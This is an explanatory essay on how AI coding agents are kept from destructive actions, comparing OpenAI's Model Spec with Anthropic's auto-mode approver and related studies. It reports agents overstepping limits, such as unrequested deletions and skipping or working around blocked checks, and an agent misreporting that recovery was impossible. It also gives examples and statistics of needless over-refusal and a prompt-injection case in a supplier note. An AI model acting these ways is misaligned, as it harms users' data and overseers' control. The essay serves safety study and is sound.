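A developer must decide when a model should pause before training it to do so. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents on 12 September 2025, and OpenAI (2025) sets them out at length in the version of 27 October that year. The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. A few of the changes affect agents with write access.

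Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. Anthropic has also written explicit rules for auto mode, in which a second model checks Claude Code's commands. These rules cover much of the same ground as the Spec's principles for agents. The second model applies them even when Claude has misjudged a situation, whereas OpenAI's models have to apply the Spec to themselves.

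### Staying within the request

In the 2025 Spec, an agent works within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope covers which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it must pause for approval. The user can set the scope through the product, for example by switching on automatic code changes, or the model can propose one. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example that appears in both versions. A user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline.

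The model may not exceed these limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. In the 2025 text, only the original user or developer can widen them. A rule like this would have ruled out the PocketOS deletion, which nobody had requested or approved. (That agent ran on a Claude model, so OpenAI's Spec didn't apply to it.)

OpenAI also wanted the scope recorded in fields such as the tools allowed and the maximum cost, plus a time after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. A harness could store and enforce this record, as it could individual approvals.

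In auto mode, Anthropic tells the checking model to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gave the model more room, letting it make a safe guess and state its assumptions. The model was supposed to avoid trivial questions by assuming that the user wants what a reasonable person would want. The two approaches are closer on destructive actions, because OpenAI told its models to be cautious wherever a misunderstanding could have irreversible consequences.

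### Side effects and irreversible actions

The 2025 Spec told models to prefer the least disruptive approach and, where possible, one they can reverse without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, the model might back up the current state, complete a successful dry run, and record what it did and how to undo it.

In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for help unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting promotional emails from the last six months. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Showing the list is sensible because it gives the user something new to judge. But the user had plainly asked for the deletion, so asking again whether it is acceptable comes close to a needless question.

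The 2026 version changed this principle from a root-level rule, which no user or developer could override, to a user-level rule, which applies unless someone explicitly overrides it. Mowshowitz regrets the change. He seems to have consulted Claude Opus, and he reports its answer that the change makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. That is plausible for ordinary requests, since the old rule applied within the agreed scope and a user could always include a deletion in that scope. The change may matter when someone writes "finish this tonight and ignore side effects". Under the old rule, the model still had to look for the least disruptive way to do the task, but now that instruction might switch the principle off. "Finish this tonight" alone should not, because it only expresses urgency and the override has to be explicit.

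Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the same change brought clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. Two examples in Clubic's account suggest that OpenAI still interprets broad permissions narrowly. In one, a user tells a model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but only bereaved travellers qualify. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must tell the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay. In the other, a model may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must still stop in a case involving the supplier's bank details.

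Under a related rule that remains at root level, the model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only *side* effects, since a requested deletion can be just as real. The rule helps discourage an agent with write access from assuming that a volume or database belongs to staging.

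Anthropic relies more on named categories. Auto mode has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, such as overwriting shared code history, mass-deleting cloud storage, and changing shared jobs that the agent didn't create. Anthropic also gives the example of an agent that tried again after its deployment failed a preliminary check, using an option that skips the check. It's easier to test a command against a list than against a principle such as "minimise side effects", but a list can miss a dangerous command that nobody anticipated.

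### Approvals that arrive through another agent

A main agent often splits a large task among *subagents*, each of which does one part. Suppose a user asks for help with storage costs, and the main agent tells a subagent, "Delete the 2024 logs. The user has approved this." The user may have approved the deletion, or the main agent may have inferred approval from the request.

The subagent has trouble telling these apart because, as Anthropic explains, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. Every task therefore looks authorised. Auto mode checks the instruction when the main agent delegates the task, while the conversation with the user still shows who chose the action. It also checks the subagent's commands and reviews its full history before the results go back. If that review finds a problem, auto mode only attaches a warning to the results, which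 can alert the main agent to the problem but can't restore deleted logs.

Under the 2025 Spec, messages from assistants and tools have no authority by default. Subagents must work within the same scope as the agent that started them and obey the same requests to stop. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes give relevant tool outputs implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A subagent could reasonably follow a project file that describes how to run the tests. But another agent's statement that "the user has approved this" is at most evidence of an approval, and the subagent should look for the user's actual approval before it deletes anything.

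Mowshowitz notes that a new passage in the 2026 Spec forbids a model to circumvent a restriction through delegation or indirect action. This should prevent behaviour like Codex's Python workaround, which Grigorev described. Anthropic similarly tells Claude to find a safer way when it is blocked, and not to bypass the block.

### What the published tests cover

These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI has admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

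*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures its models' compliance with the Spec. The test has 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The researchers warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight its prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur.

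The test covers only text, so a model can pass it by writing a good reply about deletion without having a database it could delete. Guo and Wolfe write that OpenAI measures behaviour in agentic settings internally, but they give no scores. Their 87% therefore does not measure how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would drop the wrong table.

Anthropic reports overeager behaviour in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's abilities and risks. The company's post on auto mode mentions the card and lists similar incidents from its internal log, including attempted migrations against a production database. The error rates in that post measure how well the automated approver catches such actions, not how often Claude attempts them. Outside tests such as OverEager-Bench are more informative than either document about how often it does.

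### One request, three replies

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop tells an assistant with write access, "Drop the old customers table." Dropping a table deletes it and all its rows. Only one table fits the description, `customers_old` in the production database, and the finance team's monthly invoicing job still reads it.

A bare refusal might be:

> "I'm sorry, but I can't delete production data."

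The assistant is right to stop, but the developer can't tell whether it lacks permission, is following a blanket rule or has found a problem. Developers often have their own database access. This one could run the command in a few seconds, and the invoicing job would fail despite the refusal.

A useful refusal gives them a reason not to:

> "I haven't dropped `customers_old` from the production database. The finance team's invoicing job read it on 1 October and would probably fail at its next run on 1 November. The table also holds 312 customers who are missing from the new `customers` table. I checked the job's code and run history, but I can't see whether anyone outside this project uses the table, and I haven't tested the backup. I can export the 312 customers to a file now, which changes nothing in the database. The finance team owns the job, so they need to agree before anyone drops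 the table."

Now suppose that the same request refers to a table in staging. The developer made it that morning as a copy, no program reads it, and the original is intact. The assistant replies:

> "Dropping `customers_old` is irreversible and may affect other systems. Please confirm that you have a verified backup, that no application depends on this table and that you are authorised to delete it."

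This refusal is unnecessary, although it sounds more responsible than the bare one because it names the table and the danger. The assistant could have found the first two answers by reading, and the developer owns the copy and has asked the assistant to delete it. The assistant should have dropped the table and reported that the original was untouched.

A model can explain its refusals well and still refuse too often. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured how often models that stopped in hazardous scenarios named the specific missing condition. With no special instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 95.6% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 49.2%, as judged by a model. Yet Opus went ahead in fewer than a third of the safe scenarios.

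### What each part of the refusal is for

The useful reply has six parts:

- It states exactly which part of the request the assistant declined. If the developer had also asked for a new index, the reply should say that the index is in place, so that nobody adds it again.
- It gives the full name and the environment of each object at stake. The volume identifier at PocketOS revealed neither its purpose nor its environment.
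- It describes a specific consequence. The developer can check whether an invoicing job will fail on 1 November, but can do little with "may affect other systems".
- It separates what the assistant checked from what it couldn't check. Replit's agent failed to do this when it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible.
- It offers a narrower or reversible step that the assistant can take now, so the work doesn't have to stop completely.
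- It names who could authorise the rest. Without this, the developer may simply insist, although their insistence wouldn't give the assistant the finance team's approval.

What the assistant emphasizes should depend on why it stopped. If it is missing a detail, it only needs to ask a clarifying question, but if it lacks approval, it should ask for confirmation of the exact action. If it can't verify a fact, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want it to make one limited check and then either continue or hand the decision to a person. That person needs to know what the assistant tried, which condition it couldn't meet and what they have to decide.

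### Does caution make people switch safeguards off?

A developer who receives the needless reply ten times a day will look for a way to stop it. Claude Code has an option that skips every permission prompt, though Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that confirmations for trivial actions could lead to approval fatigue.

Too much caution can therefore reduce safety overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict safeguard stops 90% of harmful actions, but a fifth of users find it so annoying that they switch it off. Across all users, it stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A milder safeguard that stops 80% would prevent more harmful actions if everyone left it on.

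Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian answer this objection with what they call *informed abstention*, in which an agent blocks only its next action, not the whole task. The agent names the unmet condition, takes a step towards meeting it and records the pause. It carries on once the condition is met.

They built this as three checks in the harness, which run before each command:

1. Are all the required details present?
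2. Can the agent confirm the state of the system it is about to change? The harness tries up to five times, half a second apart.
3. Has the user explicitly authorised this action? A separate model reads the conversation, but not the agent's reasoning, and decides.

The researchers compared these checks with a written instruction to pause and with no instruction. The table shows how many of the 24 safe scenarios each model carried out.

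| Model | No instruction | Written instruction | Checks in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.2% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.8% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

The written instruction made both Claude models nearly useless on these tasks, while GPT-5.4-mini and the Gemini models became more willing to carry out safe requests. A team therefore can't predict the effect of such an instruction without testing it on its own model. With the checks, every model in the table except Llama carried out more safe scenarios than with the written instruction or with no instruction. Llama carried out four fewer than with no instruction, but it stopped in 87.5% of hazardous scenarios, up from 50.8%, an exchange most teams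 would accept for a production database.

The results support the approach less firmly than the table suggests. The three experimental conditions used different system prompts, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement. The scenarios were simulated without human participants, so the study doesn't show whether users would leave the checks on. The researchers also report that the checks gave a reason for 100% of their blocks, but this follows from the design, since each check can block only for the condition it tests. The figure doesn't show whether users would find the reasons helpful.

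The third check is also hard to get right. A program that looks for "yes", "confirm" or "proceed" would miss "go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed". A model can understand that sentence, but it will reject some real approvals if it is strict and accept some that nobody gave if it is lenient. Someone has to write rules for every tool, too. A small team can do this for a handful of infrastructure tools, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that it becomes a burden with hundreds of different services.

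The objection is therefore strong against a general instruction to be careful, which some models apply to everything, but weaker against a check that fires only when a particular condition is missing and stops once the user supplies it.

Developers also have an incentive to make models too bold. In the database tasks of AgentBench, a test of agents that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian examine, the score depends only on the final state of the table, so an agent that guesses the right record gets the same credit as one that looked it up. They also cite an analysis of tests for web-browsing agents in which an agent that declined to act and one that leaked a credit card number both scored zero. The researchers call the resulting tendency to proceed *compliance bias*. They use the same term for Claude's reluctance to carry out authorised work, where it fits badly, but they are right that a score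 based only on completed tasks can't reveal either problem.

### Why a refusal should come before the first change

Suppose that the finance team in the invented example agrees to give up the old table. The developer asks the assistant to complete the move, which takes five steps:

1. Close the shop to new orders.
2. Copy the 312 missing customers to the new table.
3. Point the invoicing job and the shop at the new table.
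4. Reopen the shop.
5. Drop `customers_old`.

If the assistant objects to step 5 before it starts, nothing has changed and the developer can choose another plan. If it raises the same objection after step 1 and ends its turn, the shop stays closed. If it stops after step 3, the programs use the new table but customers still can't order. The next good place to stop is after step 4, when everything works and the old table only takes up space.

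The assistant should therefore read the whole plan and check the conditions for every step before taking the first one. It can then ask all its questions at once, which interrupts the developer less. Delaying these checks can remove options because, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out, an irreversible early action limits which corrections remain possible.

Some problems only appear during the work. A check made at the start can also go out of date, as a Terraform plan can, so the assistant should check again immediately before an irreversible step. If the copy in step 2 fails, the assistant should reopen the shop on the old table, if the request covers this, and then explain what went wrong. This returns the system to the nearest working state, whereas the assistant shouldn't continue to step 5 or stop with the shop closed.

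If the developer writes "stop" after step 1, however, the assistant should make no further changes, even ones that look like tidying up, because the developer may know something it doesn't. It can reply that the shop is still closed and that one command would reopen it, then wait. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 Spec has a new section requiring models to support attempts to correct them or shut them down.

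The harness may also interrupt a task. In Anthropic's auto mode, it stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and brings in a person. If the agent has no screen where it could ask someone, the harness ends the process. In the shop example, that could happen between steps 1 and 4.

An agent can't prevent every interruption, but it can plan for one, as OpenAI asked in the 2025 Spec. It can set the shop to reopen automatically after ten minutes. It can also copy the 312 customers in a single *transaction*, a group of database changes that either all take effect or all fail, so a crash halfway through leaves no partial copy. It drops the old table last, after the new one has worked without it for a while.

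## Claude Code's permission prompts and the automated check that became the default

Anthropic built auto mode to replace permission prompts, which protect a system only if somebody reads them. In Claude Code's original default, now called Manual mode, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it edited a file, ran a shell command or reached the network. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users therefore could not start a large task and walk away. Even a modest task, such as reorganising a login module, can trigger dozens of prompts, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026).

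Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

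If 99 of every 100 commands are safe, an attentive user will approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts. Anthropic therefore compares the prompts with plan mode, in which Claude studies the project, writes a plan of changes and waits for approval. Users reject 39% of these plans.

People do seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command, but some of the gap in rejections comes from how plan approval works. The button for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning", and the user then says what to change, so many of those rejections may be about design choices rather than danger. Measuring how many dangerous commands people miss requires planting some in a test.

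### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and they knew only that it was a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. In each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run it, because only the text had changed.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's approver blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often their decisions differed, and subtraction gives the other two cells of this table.

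| | Approver blocked it | Approver allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the approver stopped alone.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the approver's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest published measurement of approval fatigue with coding agents, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the planted command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

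Fatigue explains only part of the problem, however. Early in a session, people still missed five of every six dangerous commands. They may have already had the habit of clicking "allow", failed to understand the command, or seen no reason to protect a test environment. On these figures, asking less often could by itself raise the catch rate from 5% to about 17% at most. Any larger improvement would have to come from changing the information in the prompt or from using something other than a prompt.

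### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls its automated approver a classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and the company's first report describe the order in which Claude Code handles each action:

1. It compares the action with the rules that the user or their company has written. A *deny* rule blocks the action, an *ask* rule brings up a permission prompt, and an *allow* rule lets the action run. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to run any code.
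2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without further checks, since users can review such edits in version control.
3. It sends everything else to the approver. A fast filter answers with a single yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter wants to block, the same model takes a slower second look at the same material, reasons step by step, and may overrule the filter.
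5. If the second look confirms the block, the command doesn't run. The agent receives the denial in place of the command's result and can try a safer way.
6. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Any allowed action resets the count of three, but not the count of 20. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

In the original design, the denial came with a reason, but in most sessions the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", which makes it harder to give the user a useful refusal. Unattended runs no longer end after repeated blocks; the agent carries on without running the blocked action.

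The automated approver reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file, and the agent's commands, except simple lookups. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the commands' output. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a claim such as "the user approved this earlier" couldn't cause a bad decision. It removed the output because an attacker can plant instructions there. In Anthropic's tests, the approver did worse on overeager actions when it also saw explanations and output. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the agent's commands, but then it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

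Without the output, the approver can't check many facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the approver can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or invented it.

Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for such work and passes the result to the approver. The approver also blocks a forced deletion if the folder's name is stored in a variable whose value has not appeared in its input. The agent can try again with the full path written out.

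### What happens to "clean up old branches"

In the case from Anthropic's incident log, suppose that the shared server holds 14 branches and the agent considers nine of them old. (The numbers and branch names are illustrative.)

The agent first lists the branches, which runs without a check because it changes nothing. The list goes to the agent but not to the approver. The agent then issues one command to delete nine named branches from the server. No rule covers this command, so it goes to the fast filter, which flags it as a deletion on a shared system.

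On its second look, the approver compares the command with the user's four-word message. The user didn't mention the server or name a branch, so the approver blocks the command. The agent can now show the user the nine branch names and ask which branches to delete, and from where.

A reply of "yes, those nine" might not be enough, because the approver never received the agent's list. "Delete login-test and banner-2024 from the server" contains everything the approver needs to match the request to a command, but not whether a colleague has unfinished work on login-test. The agent's list may include this, but the approver has to rely on the user's decision to delete the branch.

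### Error rates

Anthropic tested the approver on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions. The table gives the share it got wrong.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because an agent that stopped at every twelfth harmless action would be tiresome to use. With the second look, the false-block rate is 0.4%, or about one in 250 actions, and each false block usually requires one retry.

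The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It comes from nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample may also be biased, because it includes only actions that an employee rejected or that someone flagged afterwards, and so leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic ran this test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the approver. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's August report gives no new figure for the 52 actions.

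When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the approver seldom blocks a harmless action. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the approver would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about five of every six blocks would be mistakes. Claude Code lists recent denials, and the user can press a key to retry one with manual approval. Users who learn that most denials are mistakes may start doing this without reading the action. They would still face far fewer decisions than with a prompt for every command.

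### Consent that covers a different action

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark as consent. In one example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the approver took this as permission for a *force-push*, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. In other cases, it took the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as consent.

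The same could happen with the branches. Suppose the user had told the agent an hour earlier to delete banner-2024 from the server. When the agent tries to delete nine branches, the approver might take that message as evidence that the user is happy to lose old branches, although the user agreed to lose only one, whose contents they knew. A harness that stored each approval with the exact action it covered, as in the design by Hua and colleagues, would have no approval on record for the other eight.

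Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the approver's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its later documentation divides the blocking rules into *hard* and *soft* denies. Nothing the user writes can override a hard deny, which by default covers sending private data to outsiders. A soft deny covers destructive actions, and doesn't apply if the user's message "directly and specifically describes the exact action". Anthropic explains that a request to clean up a repository doesn't authorise a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does.

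This standard is sensible, but the same model still has to decide whether a message meets it. Destructive actions are in the soft group, so the safety of a database can depend on that decision.

Specific consent can also rest on a misunderstanding. Auto mode now blocks "terraform destroy" by default, which would have interrupted the agent that deleted Grigorev's course platform. But Grigorev agreed with the command, and if he had typed "yes, run terraform destroy", his message would have met the standard for specific consent. The approver would not have received any Terraform preview listing the live database. A deny rule would have stopped the command even with his consent, because Claude Code applies deny rules before it runs the approver, and no message in the conversation can override them.

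Auto mode enforces a user's stated restrictions more firmly than the harnesses in the earlier incidents did. If a user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the approver blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent thinks the condition has been met. This would have given some force to a code freeze like Lemkin's. However, the approver reads the restriction from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove it, as may have happened to Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

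Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop for clarifying questions, which makes the consent problem harder. In UnderSpecBench, agents that acted on a vague request often chose the wrong object. If an agent asks fewer questions, more of its guesses reach the approver, which isn't shown the lookups behind them.

### How much the comparison with people proves

Anthropic sells the product it was testing. Its testers were also not working on their own projects, so they lost nothing by approving a dangerous command in an artificial environment. Someone looking after their own company's database would probably read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low for them, though it is unknown by how much.

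The choice of command also favoured the approver, whose main weakness is judging whether the user consented. A clearly dangerous command unrelated to the user's work leaves little doubt about consent, so the 89% mostly measures how well the approver recognises danger. The 52 overeager actions are closer to the mistakes that worry an operator, because in those cases the agent was trying to do what the user wanted.

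Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions manually with sessions in auto mode. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. It found harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, and that were at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

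Unlike those in the tester study, these sessions involved people's real work. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the chance of harm in an ordinary session. They would also differ if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provided a partial outside check of the approver by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the approver more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. About half of the earlier misses disappeared even in a set of attacks Anthropic never saw, which suggests the improvement was real. However, the test used attacks designed to fool the approver, which differ from ordinary mistakes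 such as misjudging which branch is old.

*Let the Agent Do It?* summarises an experiment by a researcher named Yan that also casts doubt on human approval. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some left the decision to an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences they would accept. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. When participants could set a standing rule, they mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the action came up, when they were least likely to think about it.

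Despite auto mode's results, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its first report, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. The evidence fits this advice. The automated approver did much better than people who clicked through prompts, but nobody has compared it with an engineer who knows the system and expects to review one important command.

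A team can follow the advice and keep auto mode by writing ask rules, which always bring up a prompt, for a few dangerous commands. These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss a variant. Anthropic warns that a rule for `git push` doesn't catch the same push written as `git -C <folder> push`. A narrow allow rule can also let through a command with a destructive option that the rule's author never thought of, and the approver won't see the command. Claude Code has a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands while auto mode is on, but it adds a short wait to each command.

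### Asking only about what nobody can undo

Another approach is to ask for confirmation based on whether an action can be undone, regardless of what the user has said. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and edits files. The user and the agent first agree on a plan, which the user can edit and must accept before anything runs. An *action guard* then stops the agent for approval before high-stakes steps. It sorts actions into those that are always, maybe or never irreversible, so only the middle group needs case-by-case judgement.

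Always asking before an action that can never be undone avoids the approver's main failure, which is mistaking something in the conversation for consent. The assistant would then also ask about a deletion the user has just requested by name, even though Anthropic's rules would allow that deletion. As with the newsletter deletion in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the question is worthwhile only if the user learns something new from it.

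The three groups suit a fixed set of functions better than a shell. A developer can mark "send payment" as always irreversible and "read page" as never irreversible. But a shell command that deletes a folder may remove a temporary copy or the only copy, so most commands that change anything would fall into the middle group. To sort those, a system needs to know what each command would do, and approval based on observed effects aims to provide that information.

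Claude Code's users push back most often at the planning stage, which is another reason to agree on a plan first. But a plan that says "remove outdated branches" leaves open the same question as the original request.

### The case for keeping people involved

Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, and concluded that people remain indispensable. Fifteen of the 21 products asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules. They found no product that relied on a model to check actions against the user's original request, although several papers had proposed this.

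Part of that argument is already out of date. AI News Hub's *Claude Code Gets Auto Mode With AI-Based Permission Controls* (2026) dates auto mode's first release to 24 March 2026, shortly before the survey's cut-off. Auto mode's approver checks actions against what the user asked for, and since Anthropic made auto mode the default, current industry practice is no longer good evidence that such a check can't be trusted. The survey also rates approval at runtime as a strong guarantee with a heavy burden, but the tester study suggests that the burden can remove most of the guarantee.

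It is still true, as the survey also argued, that some requests are ambiguous because only the user knows the deciding fact, and no model can recover it from the words. Whether "old branches" includes the ones on the server is one such fact. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it similarly warned in its announcement that the approver might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. A better approver would block more of these cases, but the user would still have to say what they meant.

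Wang and colleagues propose combining automated filtering for the clear cases with human judgement for the rest. Auto mode with a few ask rules is close to this.

### What developers report about their own care

Two studies from late 2026 asked developers how they handle permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

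In the same survey, 76.6% of developers said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 13.6% catch rate in the tester study, because people can intend to check deletions and still miss some. The survey relies on self-reports, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose, so a careful developer's real catch rate may well lie between the two.

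The researchers also advise against reading repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. This advice also applies to the approver, because an earlier approval it takes as evidence of consent may be a click the user barely noticed making.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code, so even a thorough code review may not reveal the damage.

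Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they used no more safeguards than other developers. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. A survey can't show what causes the gap, but this one makes it doubtful that warning people about past incidents would be enough to make them read prompts.

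Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the exact lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Most respondents also wanted to be asked at the points where Anthropic recommends human review: 65% before the agent changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous.

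### From preview to default

Auto mode began as a research preview for teams. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, including when a company uses Claude through another cloud provider. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, was working with version 2.1.322 on 12 November 2026, so the wider default had arrived by then.

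Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those of users who chose that default and of organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health records. Companies can also turn auto mode off for everyone.

Unattended runs also start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode. In that mode, an unattended run denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program has approved it, so a nightly maintenance job can't delete anything simply because nobody is present to object. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also denies an action in Auto mode if the automated check fails and the server returns no verdict.

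## What a person should see before approving: the Cumulative Consent Ledger study

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, but a reviewer can judge only what the approval screen shows. When Grigorev agreed to "terraform destroy", the command itself looked right, but it was dangerous because the agent had earlier replaced the state file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, helps people catch requests like this.

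In the study's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and says the outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's limit.

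The researchers call a violation *local* if a reviewer can see it from the request alone, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, and *cumulative* if the reviewer can see it only by connecting the request with earlier steps.

### Four screens for the same decision

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice rounds, each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

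The plain prompt briefly described the next action. The second screen added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of every earlier event. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant events and stated their combined consequence.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
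|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

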